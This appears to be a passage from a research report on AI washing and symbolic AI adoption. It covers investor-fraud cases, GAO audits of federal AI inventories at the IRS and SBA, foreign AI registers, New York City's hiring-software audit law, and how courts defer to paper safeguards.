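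The fraud allegations against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, are still unproven. Saniger told investors that the app used AI to complete online purchases without human help, and raised more than $40 million. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the real automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Saniger had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, so the project may have begun as an honest attempt. But prosecutors say he restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and told staff to keep the figure secret. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to avoid collecting such data, whereas Nate allegedly had it and hid it.

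Saniger has pleaded not guilty. *The First Real Test*, a mid-2026 review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes his case as the first over AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement. It also covers Kubient, an advertising company that claimed its AI stopped far more fraud than rival products but had no data to support this. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Prison is a much stronger deterrent for an executive than Delphia's fine was for the company.

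The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, began a campaign called Operation AI Comply in 2024. State of AI, a website that compiles such cases, lists one against Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text. Workado claimed the software was 98% accurate, but its actual accuracy was 53%, not much better than chance. The company had to accept monitoring of its compliance.

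Two later cases involve AI companies, but the accusations are of ordinary financial deception and depend little on whether the AI worked. In April 2026 prosecutors charged two former executives of iLearningEngines, a now-bankrupt seller of AI business software, with inventing "virtually all" of its customer relationships and revenue, according to Carrier Management (2026). In August the start-up GenesisAI and its founder settled a case over projected revenue, valuation and customer demand, according to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026). The AI label may have helped both companies attract investors.

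### Whether anyone ordered it

Most of this evidence concerns companies that wanted money from investors or customers, and only part of it shows pressure from someone with authority over the organisation.

| Evidence | Whom the claims had to satisfy | Pressure from a board, owner or government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buybacks | Shareholders | Yes, large investors asked for them |
| American chief executives with large shareholdings | The stock market | Indirect, because the company ties their wealth to the share price |
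| Chinese companies in subsidised industries | Investors and perhaps officials | Plausible but untested |
| Delphia, Global Predictions, Presto, Nate and Kubient | Investors or customers | None that the authorities describe |

The buyback study is the closest match to mandated AI adoption, although it isn't about AI. Owners demanded a policy, managers announced it, and companies with strong boards carried out somewhat more of it. The enforcement cases are better evidence on imitation. Presto had made most of its money from tablets for paying at the table, and it moved towards AI as it prepared to go public. Its executives could see what investors were buying, so nobody had to order the change.

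An organisation under a mandate can also repeat a seller's false claim in good faith. Suppose a restaurant chain's owners order it to automate, and it buys a system like Presto's without knowing that people abroad type in the orders. If the chain then reports automated ordering to its owners, its claim is inflated, but it isn't complying symbolically because it believes what it says. The FTC has begun to pursue false claims passed on in this way. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes recent actions in which the FTC charged vendors that gave other companies deceptive marketing material for their customers.

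### Claims that nobody can disprove

Enforcement works against statements that can be proved false. Labaton's *Consequences Clear for Firms that are AI Washing*, by a law firm that represents investors, says that fraud claims are strong when the misleading statements are "specific and verifiable". A company that says it is embracing AI has little to fear. The SEC acted on Presto's false claims about who took the orders. But in November 2023 Presto's chairman also told investors that he believed the company was "one of the most immediately actionable and scalable vertical applications of AI", and nobody can show that he didn't believe it. Livewire Markets' *One in three ASX companies make unvalidated AI mentions* uses this remark as an example of AI talk without figures, which an investment manager found in a third of Australian listed companies. The manager designed the test itself, so the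 proportion is only a rough guide.

The cases also over-represent companies that ran into trouble. Nate collapsed, iLearningEngines went bankrupt and Nasdaq suspended trading in Presto's shares. Investors have less reason to sue a profitable company that exaggerates its AI. Quinn Emanuel counts 16 AI-related class actions by investors in 2025, up from seven in 2023 but still few compared with the 721 companies in Li's sample. The rise may reflect more exaggeration, more talk about AI in general, or more interest from lawyers.

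Some lawsuits now concern something closer to means-ends decoupling. Fortune (2026) reports that many disputes have shifted from whether a company's AI exists to whether it makes much difference to the business. A company can use a machine-learning system every day and still mislead investors about how much it earns from the system. That is harder to prove than a hidden call centre, because revenue and costs change for many reasons.

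Regulators almost never examine claims that stay inside an organisation. Chinese local governments exaggerated their DeepSeek projects to get credit from their superiors, so they defrauded no investors. A branch manager who tells head office that AI now handles half the paperwork is not defrauding investors either. But if head office repeats the figure in its annual report, the exaggeration becomes a statement to investors, and a regulator can ask for the records behind it.

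## Audits of official lists of AI systems

Regulators usually see a company's internal records only after they suspect it of misleading someone, but each US federal agency must publish a list of the AI systems it uses or plans to use, whether or not anyone suspects it. Government auditors have compared several of these lists with what they found inside the agencies.

### What agencies must report

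Each US federal agency must prepare an inventory of its AI use cases every year. A use case is a particular job that AI does, so one tool can account for several. The requirement began with *Executive Order 13960*, which President Trump signed in December 2020, and Congress wrote it into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. By the summer of 2022, most agencies had missed most of the deadlines in the government's orders on AI, according to *Agencies Begin to Comply with 2020 Executive Order on AI Transparency*, an article by the privacy campaign group EPIC.

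In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, replaced the Biden administration's rules on agencies' use of AI with memo M-25-21. The memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires agencies to "lean forward" on adopting AI, remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements, publish strategies that make adoption a priority, and keep updating their inventories of AI systems. Each agency must have a chief AI officer, who both promotes adoption and maintains the inventory. OMB set no target for the number of systems, but an officer whose job is to promote adoption has little reason to remove idle systems from the list.

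OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to list AI that they are developing, buying, piloting or running, or have retired since the previous list, and says they should include a system when in doubt. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and most research are exempt. Agencies may withhold entries from the public where the law allows it, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. The form leaves out much of what a reader would need to tell whether a deployment is only symbolic.

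| What a reader might want to know | What the 2025 form provides |
| --- | --- |
| Does anyone use the system? | Its stage of development. OMB counts a system as operational if the agency is actively authorising it or using it |
| Has it helped? | The benefits the agency expects, with no field for results |
| When did it start work? | One date, for either the start of a pilot or full operation |
| Who answers for it? | An email address, which the agency may replace with a general one in the public version |
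| Did anyone test it before use? | An answer only for deployed "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety |

For twenty common uses of AI, including drafting documents, sorting email, summarising reports and writing code, agencies only have to certify that they have them, without describing each one. The permits office's unopened drafting assistant would be included in one line of such a list. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the largest agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. That figure measures access to chatbots, and the inventory does not show how many employees used them.

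### Twenty agencies, and then two

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the early lists. Twenty of the 23 agencies it reviewed reported about 1,200 current and planned uses for the 2022 fiscal year, and three said they had none. Only about 200 were in use. Fifteen agencies had incomplete or inaccurate entries, many of which lacked basic facts such as a system's stage of development. Two had listed things that they later decided were not AI. GAO told all fifteen to correct their lists. The Department of Homeland Security responded with its next year's inventory, but GAO found that gaps remained.

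These were early attempts at an unfamiliar task, so mistakes were likely even where everyone was trying. The agencies had several years of practice by the time of GAO's later audits. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), whose internal list grew from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. The IRS was still developing 77 of them, or 61%. More than a quarter of the entries gave no expected benefit, and nearly a tenth did not make clear whether the system was active or what stage it had reached. At least one fault appeared in 62 entries.

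Some of these faults are less serious than they sound. The form the IRS used had a single field for a system's purpose and its benefits, so a person could fill it in without mentioning a benefit. OMB has since separated the two. Some of the systems were also heavily used. Taxpayers held about 5 million sessions with the agency's voice bots and chatbots in the 2024 filing season and nearly 25 million in 2025, although these counts do not show how many people got an answer.

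The list also left out AI systems that the IRS was using, including several tools that its criminal investigators had for gathering online information to help build cases. The investigators told GAO that they planned to add seven uses to the list. If all seven were already in operation, the list of 49 such systems had missed at least one in eight. GAO had earlier found that the IRS had also left out AI used by ID.me, a company that checks taxpayers' identities for the IRS, partly with biometric technology. The officials in charge of the contract said they had not known that ID.me was using AI.

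The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans and advice, published no inventory of its AI systems from 2021 to 2023, although in 2021 it had adopted a machine-learning system to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes. According to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, SBA officials believed they had nothing to report, having asked only the information technology office. In 2024 the SBA compiled an internal list of 21 uses and promised on its website to publish an inventory by December, but did not. By March 2025, each of the 21 had been shut down, paused or never deployed.

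The SBA had listed no AI uses while an AI system was checking loans. In March 2026, about six weeks after the deadline, it published an inventory of seven uses, each with an operational date in 2025. But officials told GAO that none of the seven had end users yet or was close to full implementation, and that the agency's pause on AI was still in force.

The dates may be accurate, because OMB's form has one field for the date a system became operational or its pilot began, and the SBA may have entered the start of each pilot. But a reader of the public list could easily take the seven dates to mean seven working systems. One bill in Congress, the *SBA Artificial Intelligence Utilization Act of 2026* (2026), would require the SBA to report its use of AI, which it already had to do. Another would make it carry out GAO's recommendation to set up proper procedures.

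### What the totals measure

Officials and journalists often measure how fast the government is adopting AI by the size of the inventory. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses, a rise of 105% from 1,757 in 2024. Valerie Wirtschafter's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) gives a rise of 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100. Their 2025 totals are nearly the same, so the difference comes from how many uses each counts for 2024.

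GAO counted about 1,200 uses of AI for 2022, and Wirtschafter found 710 for 2023, about two fifths fewer. A real drop of that size would be surprising, because ChatGPT was becoming popular at the time. GAO may have included entries that agencies kept from the public, or agencies may have dropped some research projects and mistaken entries.

Reporting rules can greatly affect the number of AI uses an agency lists. NASA listed 18 in 2024 and 425 in 2025, an increase that made up over a quarter of the government's total rise. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much, and that it had started to include research and development projects after changes in the requirements and comments on its 2024 list. The Energy Department's total also rose in 2023 when it reinterpreted the rule on research, fell the next year, and then more than quadrupled to 340 in 2025.

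Wirtschafter thinks that better reporting and real growth both contributed to the increase, and the evidence supports that. Excluding NASA, the government still added about 1,000 uses, and most agencies reported more than the year before. Among uses with a reported stage, however, nearly 60% were still in development or being piloted. About 9% of all entries were systems that agencies had already retired, which OMB requires them to list for one more year.

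President Trump made the lists harder to compare on 29 September 2026, when he ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The Commerce Department renamed its list the *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory*. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still write "AI", and notes that superintelligence typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) points out that the order leaves the legal definitions unchanged for now, so a program that sorts documents can become a "super intelligence" use case without any change to the program. An agency that changes the words has fully complied with the order, but anyone who reads the new title literally will overestimate what the agency has.

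### How plans come to look like systems

OMB instructs agencies to list planned AI systems because it wants to know about them before deployment, when they are easiest to change. A list with many planned systems is therefore poor evidence of symbolic compliance, and it misleads only when somebody treats the total as a measure of use.

Other unnecessary entries come from confusion about what counts as AI. Federal employees told Wirtschafter that some agencies had listed the statistical programming languages R and Stata as use cases, sometimes more than once, while others had not. Some agencies listed one tool separately for several offices. The IRS instead listed a model for choosing tax returns to audit as one entry, although one unit had built it for research and two others were using it to select real audits. GAO considered these separate uses, but IRS officials disagreed because all three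 had a similar goal.

A department can also easily get credit for a long list by entering every idea a team has proposed. No auditor has shown that an agency did this on purpose. The NASA and Energy Department totals changed as the rules on research changed, and GAO mostly attributed the IRS's errors to missing checks and unclear guidance. But the people who compile the lists risk little by adding a harmless tool, and OMB tells them to include a tool if they are unsure.

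A researcher would have to follow the same entries over several years to tell plans from ceremonial systems. An entry that stays in development from one list to the next, with no change in its description, is worth checking in person. Following entries is difficult because agencies may remove the identification numbers from their public lists, some do not keep them, and OMB left them out of the combined lists for 2023 and 2024. Wirtschafter matched just over 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 lists by agency and name, about half of the 2024 total. Some of the rest may have ended, and others may have been renamed.

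If agencies gave each system a permanent number, anyone could calculate what share of the systems in development one year were running the next. Readers could then distinguish an agency that listed 100 planned systems and deployed 40 within two years from one that listed 100 and deployed three.

### How systems in use go missing

The omissions at the IRS and the SBA had more varied causes, and most were ordinary.

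Agencies buy much of their AI as part of a service. The IRS paid ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, and its contract officials focused on the result. Procurement staff told GAO that contracts often describe the outcome the agency wants without mentioning the technology. As of May 2025, the IRS had not checked thousands of contract documents for AI. It already had commercial software that could use AI to search the full text of contracts. This software was on the June 2025 list, but procurement officials had no plans to use it to find the missing systems.

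Staff also misunderstood the rules. Officials responsible for the missing IRS tools knew that the agency had a process for governing AI, but not that it applied to AI bought under contract. The agency's announcements had not mentioned contracts or law enforcement. The investigators also said that listing their tools might have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested that they describe such tools in general terms and keep the details on a separate, restricted list.

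Agencies may also add systems to their lists late. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a system that looks for employees who might misuse its data, but did not add it to the inventory until June 2025. The agency released its first public list in August 2022, but 43 uses it had begun before then were missing from its internal inventory until 2023 or later.

The public also sees much less than the auditors do. Of the 126 uses on the internal list, the IRS had marked 65 as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research. Only 25 of the other 61 appeared as individual entries in the inventory that the Treasury, its parent department, published in January 2026. IRS officials said the Treasury or the people running the systems had asked to withhold some of them. The reasons for these requests may have been good, but the public cannot judge them without knowing that the entries exist.

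Listing some systems creates more work than listing others, which may make the lists less accurate than carelessness alone would. A summary tool needs no safety checks, so it is easy to list. A system that helps decide whom to investigate may count as high-impact, in which case the agency has to test it, monitor it and offer a way to appeal. Nobody asks for the tests if the system isn't declared, so an official who wanted to save effort would list the summary tool and leave out the other system. The IRS's known omissions, in identity checks and criminal cases, fit this explanation, but ignorance and secrecy would produce the same kind of omissions, and GAO found no deliberate evasion. Comparing omissions among systems of different risk that the same office bought in the same way could help show whether officials leave systems out to avoid the work.

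### Removing a label

Agencies can also keep a system on the list but make it look less important. The April 2025 memo gave them a year to carry out the required safety measures for high-impact uses or stop using the systems. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their lists around the April 2026 deadline, with some adding detail and some removing the high-impact label.

The "high-impact" label depends on whether a system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. Wirtschafter calls this definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said the wording might confuse some officials and offer others a loophole, because people usually combine a system's output with their own judgement. Two agencies within the Department of Homeland Security applied it differently. The immigration enforcement agency marked systems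 as not high-impact when their output was not the principal basis for a decision. The border agency kept the label on its systems while noting that their output was not the sole basis.

In 2024 agencies had applied an older and wider label, "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". Of the uses that Brookings could match with 2025, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. More than half of the explanations cited the principal-basis rule. Eight uses gained the label. Agencies kept 85% of the old labels despite a change of government and of definition, which is some evidence of consistency. But the downgrades included systems that sort reports of threats for the FBI, where a mistake could have serious consequences.

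Agencies that kept the high-impact label often left the rest of the form unfinished. More than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about managing risk. An empty field could mean that an agency had skipped a test or had done it without recording it. Friedler made the same point about the Department of Veterans Affairs, which described its safeguards in less detail in 2025 than in 2024. The department might still be applying them, but its publication no longer gave outsiders evidence of that.

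An auditor could check whether a system's downgrade reflected a real change by looking at whether officials had started to override its output more often or consult other evidence first. If only the entry had changed, the agency would have met the deadline without changing how it used the system.

### Systems that nobody answers for

AI systems that nobody is responsible for are the hardest form of hollow adoption to find in a list, because somebody has to submit each entry and give a contact. OMB requires agencies to have accountable officials who identify and accept the risks of each use, and encourages them to choose people who also answer for the results of the work. At the IRS, each use case is supposed to have an owner in the unit that uses it. GAO reported many faults in the IRS's entries, but did not list missing contacts among them.

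No one at the IRS was in charge of its AI as a whole. Several bodies oversaw individual uses, but none managed AI spending across the agency. In March 2025, the IRS responded to changes in federal policy by suspending its central reviews of new uses and leaving oversight to each unit. It resumed the reviews in February 2026, but only for high-impact uses.

One result was duplication. The IRS had at least six projects for reading data from paper tax forms, from different suppliers and spread across five units. Two other units had each built a tool to look for problems in the same tax form. Staff at one unit said they might have saved the time and money if they had known about the other unit's tool. In 2024 the agency reviewed new projects centrally, but the reviewers did not compare them with the inventory, so they could miss duplicates.

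The IRS also did not track whether the projects saved staff time or helped to meet the agency's goals, though owners had to report how well a model performed technically. A shortage of staff explains this at least as well as a wish to avoid bad news, and the agency agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to measure results.

The staff cuts of 2025 then removed many of the people who knew the systems. The research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full-time or as part of their job, about a tenth of its staff. Some had retired or resigned, and the agency had dismissed others or put them on leave. It later rehired some but moved many of those to other work. The team that maintained the inventory lost more than three quarters of its staff and contractors. It stopped reviewing entries for quality and accepted some that gave only a name, contacts and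 a unit. Its officials said they preferred a partial entry to none, which is sensible, but the contacts in an entry stop being useful once they leave.

These losses did not necessarily leave AI systems without owners. In January 2025, a team under the chief technology officer was supporting 11 AI projects. By May, half the team had left, and the chief technology officer had paused or stopped supporting 10 of the projects. Unfinished projects tend to stop when their developers leave, but a finished system run by an outside company can continue because the company is still paid to maintain it. About 80% of the uses on the IRS's list involved contractors, and the procurement office lost over 40% of its staff between May and June. When officials in the research unit had to justify contracts to the Treasury, they struggled to answer some questions because the procurement staff who knew the technical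 details had left.

AI systems that nobody is responsible for are therefore most likely to be found among purchased services that already work. ID.me is the clearest example. Officials managed the contract but did not know that it involved AI, so for a time nobody could have been responsible for how the AI behaved. The IRS has since started adding its uses to the inventory.

The cuts could also make even an accurate, carefully managed system useless. One official said that the IRS might no longer deploy a model that ranks tax returns for audit, because there might not be enough staff to carry out the audits.

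The pressure to adopt AI continued in August 2025, when the Treasury's chief information officer told every IT organisation in the department to integrate approved AI tools into its work immediately. The memo's title described "reflexive" use of AI as a baseline expectation. The IRS had not worked out which skills it needed to support AI, and it was under a hiring freeze. These conditions are close to those in which institutional theory predicts systems that nobody owns, since the IRS was told to adopt AI with fewer people to look after the results.

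SBA officials could not explain to GAO why the agency had published no inventory in 2024 or whether it had sent one to OMB. The staff responsible for the inventory had left, and nobody had recorded their decisions. In February 2026 the agency was still working out how to fill their roles. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that the post of chief information officer changed hands several times in the early days of the second Trump administration. Yet someone at the SBA had enough authority to pause every AI system in March 2025. A bad list therefore does not prove that an agency's systems lack an owner, because an agency can control its systems without keeping a reliable record of them.

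None of these audits measured how many systems in operation have no responsible person. An auditor could find out by writing to the contact for each entry and asking who can switch the system off, when that person last looked at its output, and who would take over if they left. This would take a few days for the 49 systems in operation on the IRS's list. To find undeclared systems, the auditor would also have to go through the agency's contracts and payments.

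### Britain and the Netherlands

China's provincial ledgers cover models and computing resources. Britain requires central departments to publish a record for each algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about people. The British form has a field for a senior responsible owner, unlike the American one. The Dutch register, which opened in December 2022, also includes entries from local councils. It covers simple rule-based programs as well as AI, which avoids some of the arguments over whether a program is intelligent enough to list.

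These differences make the totals a poor way to rank the three countries. A British department could give every employee a chatbot for drafting letters without having to publish a record, while an American agency would certify it as one of the twenty common uses. A Dutch council could register a fixed formula for parking permits that the American rules might not cover. The most useful British addition is a named owner, provided the department updates the record when the owner changes jobs.

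## What hollow deployment does to later oversight

Auditors, regulators and courts often examine an AI system years after an organisation adopted it, starting with the records staff made at the time. If the adoption was hollow, those records may describe a system that nobody used or leave out one that people relied on, and the staff who could correct them may have left.

### How the problems develop

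| Problem | Chain of cause and effect | Documented | Inferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False counts | Offices list idle systems and omit working ones, so overseers who plan from the list inspect the wrong things | Wrong lists, and overseers who depend on them | Misdirected inspections |
| No owner | Nobody answers for a working system, so nobody checks it or knows where to report a fault, and the fault persists | Missing checks and unclear responsibility | Faults that last longer as a result |
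| Dormant access | An office connects a system to its data and then ignores it, so the connection stays open and somebody can start using the system later under the old approval | Approvals that nobody revisits after deployment | Later use without a review |
| Paper safeguards | An office writes safeguards for an unused system, so nothing tests them, and an auditor or judge later takes them as proof | Safeguards that exist mainly on paper, and judges who accepted similar structures in employment cases | The same sequence for an AI system that was once idle |

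Suppose a ministry can inspect 20 AI systems a year, chosen at random from a list of 100. Offices use only 40 of those, plus ten that they never listed. On average, inspectors will spend 12 visits on idle systems and reach eight of the 50 in use, whereas with an accurate list they could have reached 20. If half of the systems in use are faulty, inspectors will find about four faulty systems in 20 visits and may report a fault rate of 20%, when the true rate is 50%.

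New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to an article about a state comptroller's audit in City & State (2026), a New York politics magazine. A spokesperson for the city's technology office responded that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. A higher count could mean more use, better reporting or more entries for idle tools, so it does not answer a criticism of self-reporting.

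The trade magazine Government Technology reports that the comptroller's office also audited four New York State agencies, covering January 2019 to November 2024. *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State*, a summary by BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, adds that none of the four regularly checked its systems for accuracy, bias or reliability. The Office for the Aging was unsure whether the state's AI policy covered a companion device it provided to older people. The Department of Motor Vehicles had its own oversight policy but exempted its facial recognition system, although state guidelines clearly classed such systems as AI. If the companion device gave someone bad advice, that person might complain to the supplier or a relative, and the state might never hear of it. The audit shows that the agencies did not regularly look for faults, but it does not show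 that any particular fault went unrepaired.

A system can also lack an owner because nobody approved it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that in many companies engineers oversee AI while personnel and compliance departments oversee people. If an employee uses an engineering tool to set up an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, the compliance department may never learn of it. The paper proposes legal infrastructure to identify such agents but does not measure how common they are.

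Dormant access is the least documented problem. Suppose the permits office gives its drafting assistant access to applicants' files for the launch, with the data-protection officer's approval, and no clerk uses the assistant for two years. In that time the supplier replaces the model, and the assistant can now send letters as well as draft them. When a new manager tells the clerks to use it, nobody asks for another review because the approval is on file.

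A dormant AI system could return to use without review under the procedures described in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025). Six German officials interviewed for the paper said their colleagues did not generally treat oversight as continuing after approval or deployment. Staff consulted the oversight units when a project began, processed new kinds of data, gained features or moved to a new stage. Reviving a dormant system may involve none of these events, because on paper the office has already deployed it and connected it to the data. A new feature from the supplier should prompt a review, but only if somebody notices it. The officials described this gap in the procedure, but not a case in which a dormant system caused harm.

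Safeguards can look perfect on paper while a system is idle. Suppose the permits office promises that a clerk will check every recommendation from its screening tool. The office cannot break that promise while the tool makes no recommendations. Then it starts using the tool for 60 applications a day. At 20 minutes each, proper checks would take 20 hours a day, and the office has one clerk to do them. An auditor who reads only the written promise will still find the safeguard in place.

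Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*, found a related decline in a review of 21 field studies. Impact assessments, in which an agency sets out the possible harms of a system, improved transparency and privacy during design, but the gains eroded during implementation because organisations put documentation ahead of action. These agencies were trying to use their systems, so the decline can happen without a dormant period, though a long one would give staff more time to forget what they had promised.

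### Rules for governing AI that agencies meet in form

The policies meant to prevent these problems often become symbolic themselves. Horneber's review found both kinds of decoupling in responsible-AI policies, and Horneber sees the people who work on AI as key to the outcome. Some act as "institutional entrepreneurs" who press for the policies, and others as "custodians" who hold them back. An office that writes a good policy and gives it to an unwilling team may get the same result as one that writes a policy for show.

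Gagua and colleagues counted 75 measures for responsible AI across 21 studies. They recorded 14 instances in which a measure improved accountability as intended and 28 in which accountability failed. Audits worked better where regulation was strong and the organisation had the staff to carry them out. In fragmented organisations, audits gave outsiders more information about the system but did not make anyone answer for it. Nine of the studies came from Scandinavia, and the counts partly reflect what researchers chose to study, so they are not failure rates.

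In *Responsible implementation of AI in government*, Peters reviewed 24 articles, eight of which named no concrete mechanism for governing AI. Eight mentioned standards, but only two mentioned audits and two mentioned impact assessments. Peters concludes that many current practices are symbolic. But an article may leave out mechanisms because it is about something else, so these counts describe the research better than the agencies.

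### New York City's law on hiring software

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), in force since July 2023, applies to software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Each year the employer must have an independent auditor compare how the software treats people of different sexes and races. The employer must also post a summary of the audit online and notify candidates. If the software selects 40% of white candidates and 30% of Black candidates, the "impact ratio" is 30/40, or 0.75. By a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so it does not stop an employer from using software with a ratio of 0.5, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

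For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and look for these disclosures at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The roughly 95% of employers without an audit report were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a score 45% of the weight and an interview 55% is not covered, but would be if the weights were reversed. Outsiders cannot see how hiring managers use the scores, so they cannot tell which employers the law covers.

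The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside can tell whether a missing report is a violation. An employer without a report may have no such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the law, or may have done the audit and kept it private. Keeping it private can make financial sense. The researchers put the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), while a discrimination case that used the published figures could cost much more. Nearly all of the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8, so either the tools were fair by this measure or employers with worse results did not publish them. A wider search by Gerchick et al. (2025) found only 44 public reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024.

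The city's enforcement has been weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by a law firm that advises employers, describes a state audit published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department did not consult the city's technology office. It also did not follow its own written procedure, the Enforcement Workbook, which is the same policy-practice decoupling it was supposed to detect in others.

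The department mainly waited for complaints. When the state's auditors called the city's 311 line about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department, so a low number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. The department may not have been acting for show, since *Null Compliance* points out that the law gave it no power to investigate without a complaint. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their software where appropriate.

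### Human review that people cannot perform

Many rules depend on a person to catch a system's mistakes. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that research shows people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies still make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because the promise of a human reviewer creates a false sense of security. Vendors and agencies can then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

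This can happen even if the reviewer works hard. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The reviewer overrules 30, but only ten of those were wrong, so the review removes ten errors and adds 20. The office ends up with 60 errors instead of 50, and the 30 interventions in its records make the reviewer look careful. Only a later check of whether the final decisions were right would reveal the harm.

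A better system can still be hard to review, because a person who rarely sees an error has less reason to look for one. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI, citing the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and new state legislation.

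### How courts came to accept what employers had invented

Courts could correct such arrangements by asking whether a safeguard works, but in employment law they often did not. Managers and lawyers came to regard employers' own offices and policies as compliance, and judges eventually did too. Lauren Edelman calls this legal endogeneity, meaning that organisations help to shape the law that is supposed to control them. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, describes how grievance and evaluation procedures became signs of compliance in this way, first inside organisations and later in court.

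Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, tested what this did to employees' cases. In a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on discrimination from 1965 to 1999, law students recorded each time a judge treated an employer's policy or procedure as a sign of fairness without seriously examining it, which the researchers call deference. In one case, a company's rules required an employee to report harassment to her supervisor, who was the man she accused. The judge acknowledged the defect but ruled for the company, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

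By 1999, judges deferred in this way in more than 35% of district court opinions, up from between 20% and 30% in the 1970s and 1980s. In the appeal courts, the researchers found no deference before 1980 and almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Each structure that a judge accepted unexamined was associated with a fall of about two thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. For an employee with the sample's average chance of winning, 43%, one such structure would lower the chance to about 20%. That is almost the same as the 19% or so the employee would have had if the judge had examined the structure and found it adequate.

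Readers cannot tell from a written opinion whether deference caused the result, because the judge might have decided for the employer on other grounds and cited the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues think this cannot be the whole explanation, because the link was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees more. It also held at a stage of proceedings where judges may not draw inferences in the employer's favour. Either way, other employers can learn from each such ruling that an ineffective policy may protect them.

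Some of the conditions for the same process exist for AI. *Let's Talk* (2019), a review of Edelman's book *Working Law*, identifies ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries, the professionals who interpret the law for organisations. New York's hiring law has all of these. Its scope depends on how an employer describes its decisions, it sets no minimum ratio, and employers must hire auditors whose methods it largely leaves open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the rules let the auditor or a standards body decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. If most auditors settle on a cheap method, a court could one day accept that method as the standard for a proper audit.

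Green discusses two American cases, *Loomis* in Wisconsin and *Malenchik* in Indiana, in which courts accepted risk scores in sentencing and treated the judge's discretion as the safeguard. These rulings resemble deference, because the courts gave more weight to the safeguard's existence than to evidence that it worked. But judicial discretion is much older than risk scores, and companies did not create it to comply with a law on AI.

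According to *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), the EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out systems under a regulator's supervision, and expects regulators to adapt rules to what they learn. This could let companies' preferences into the law, but it happens openly, and the regulator can watch a system at work. *AI Governance Is Shifting From Legislatures to Courts and Bureaucrats*, an opinion piece from Texas Policy Research, claims that judges already measure responsible use of AI against professional guidance, but it describes a general tendency and does not count cases.

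It is too early to say that legal endogeneity has begun for AI. Krieger and colleagues could show it for employment law only because they had 35 years of rulings. Researchers could start now by coding each new opinion that mentions an AI policy, a human reviewer or a bias audit, and recording whether the judge asked if the measure worked.

### The governance inversion hypothesis

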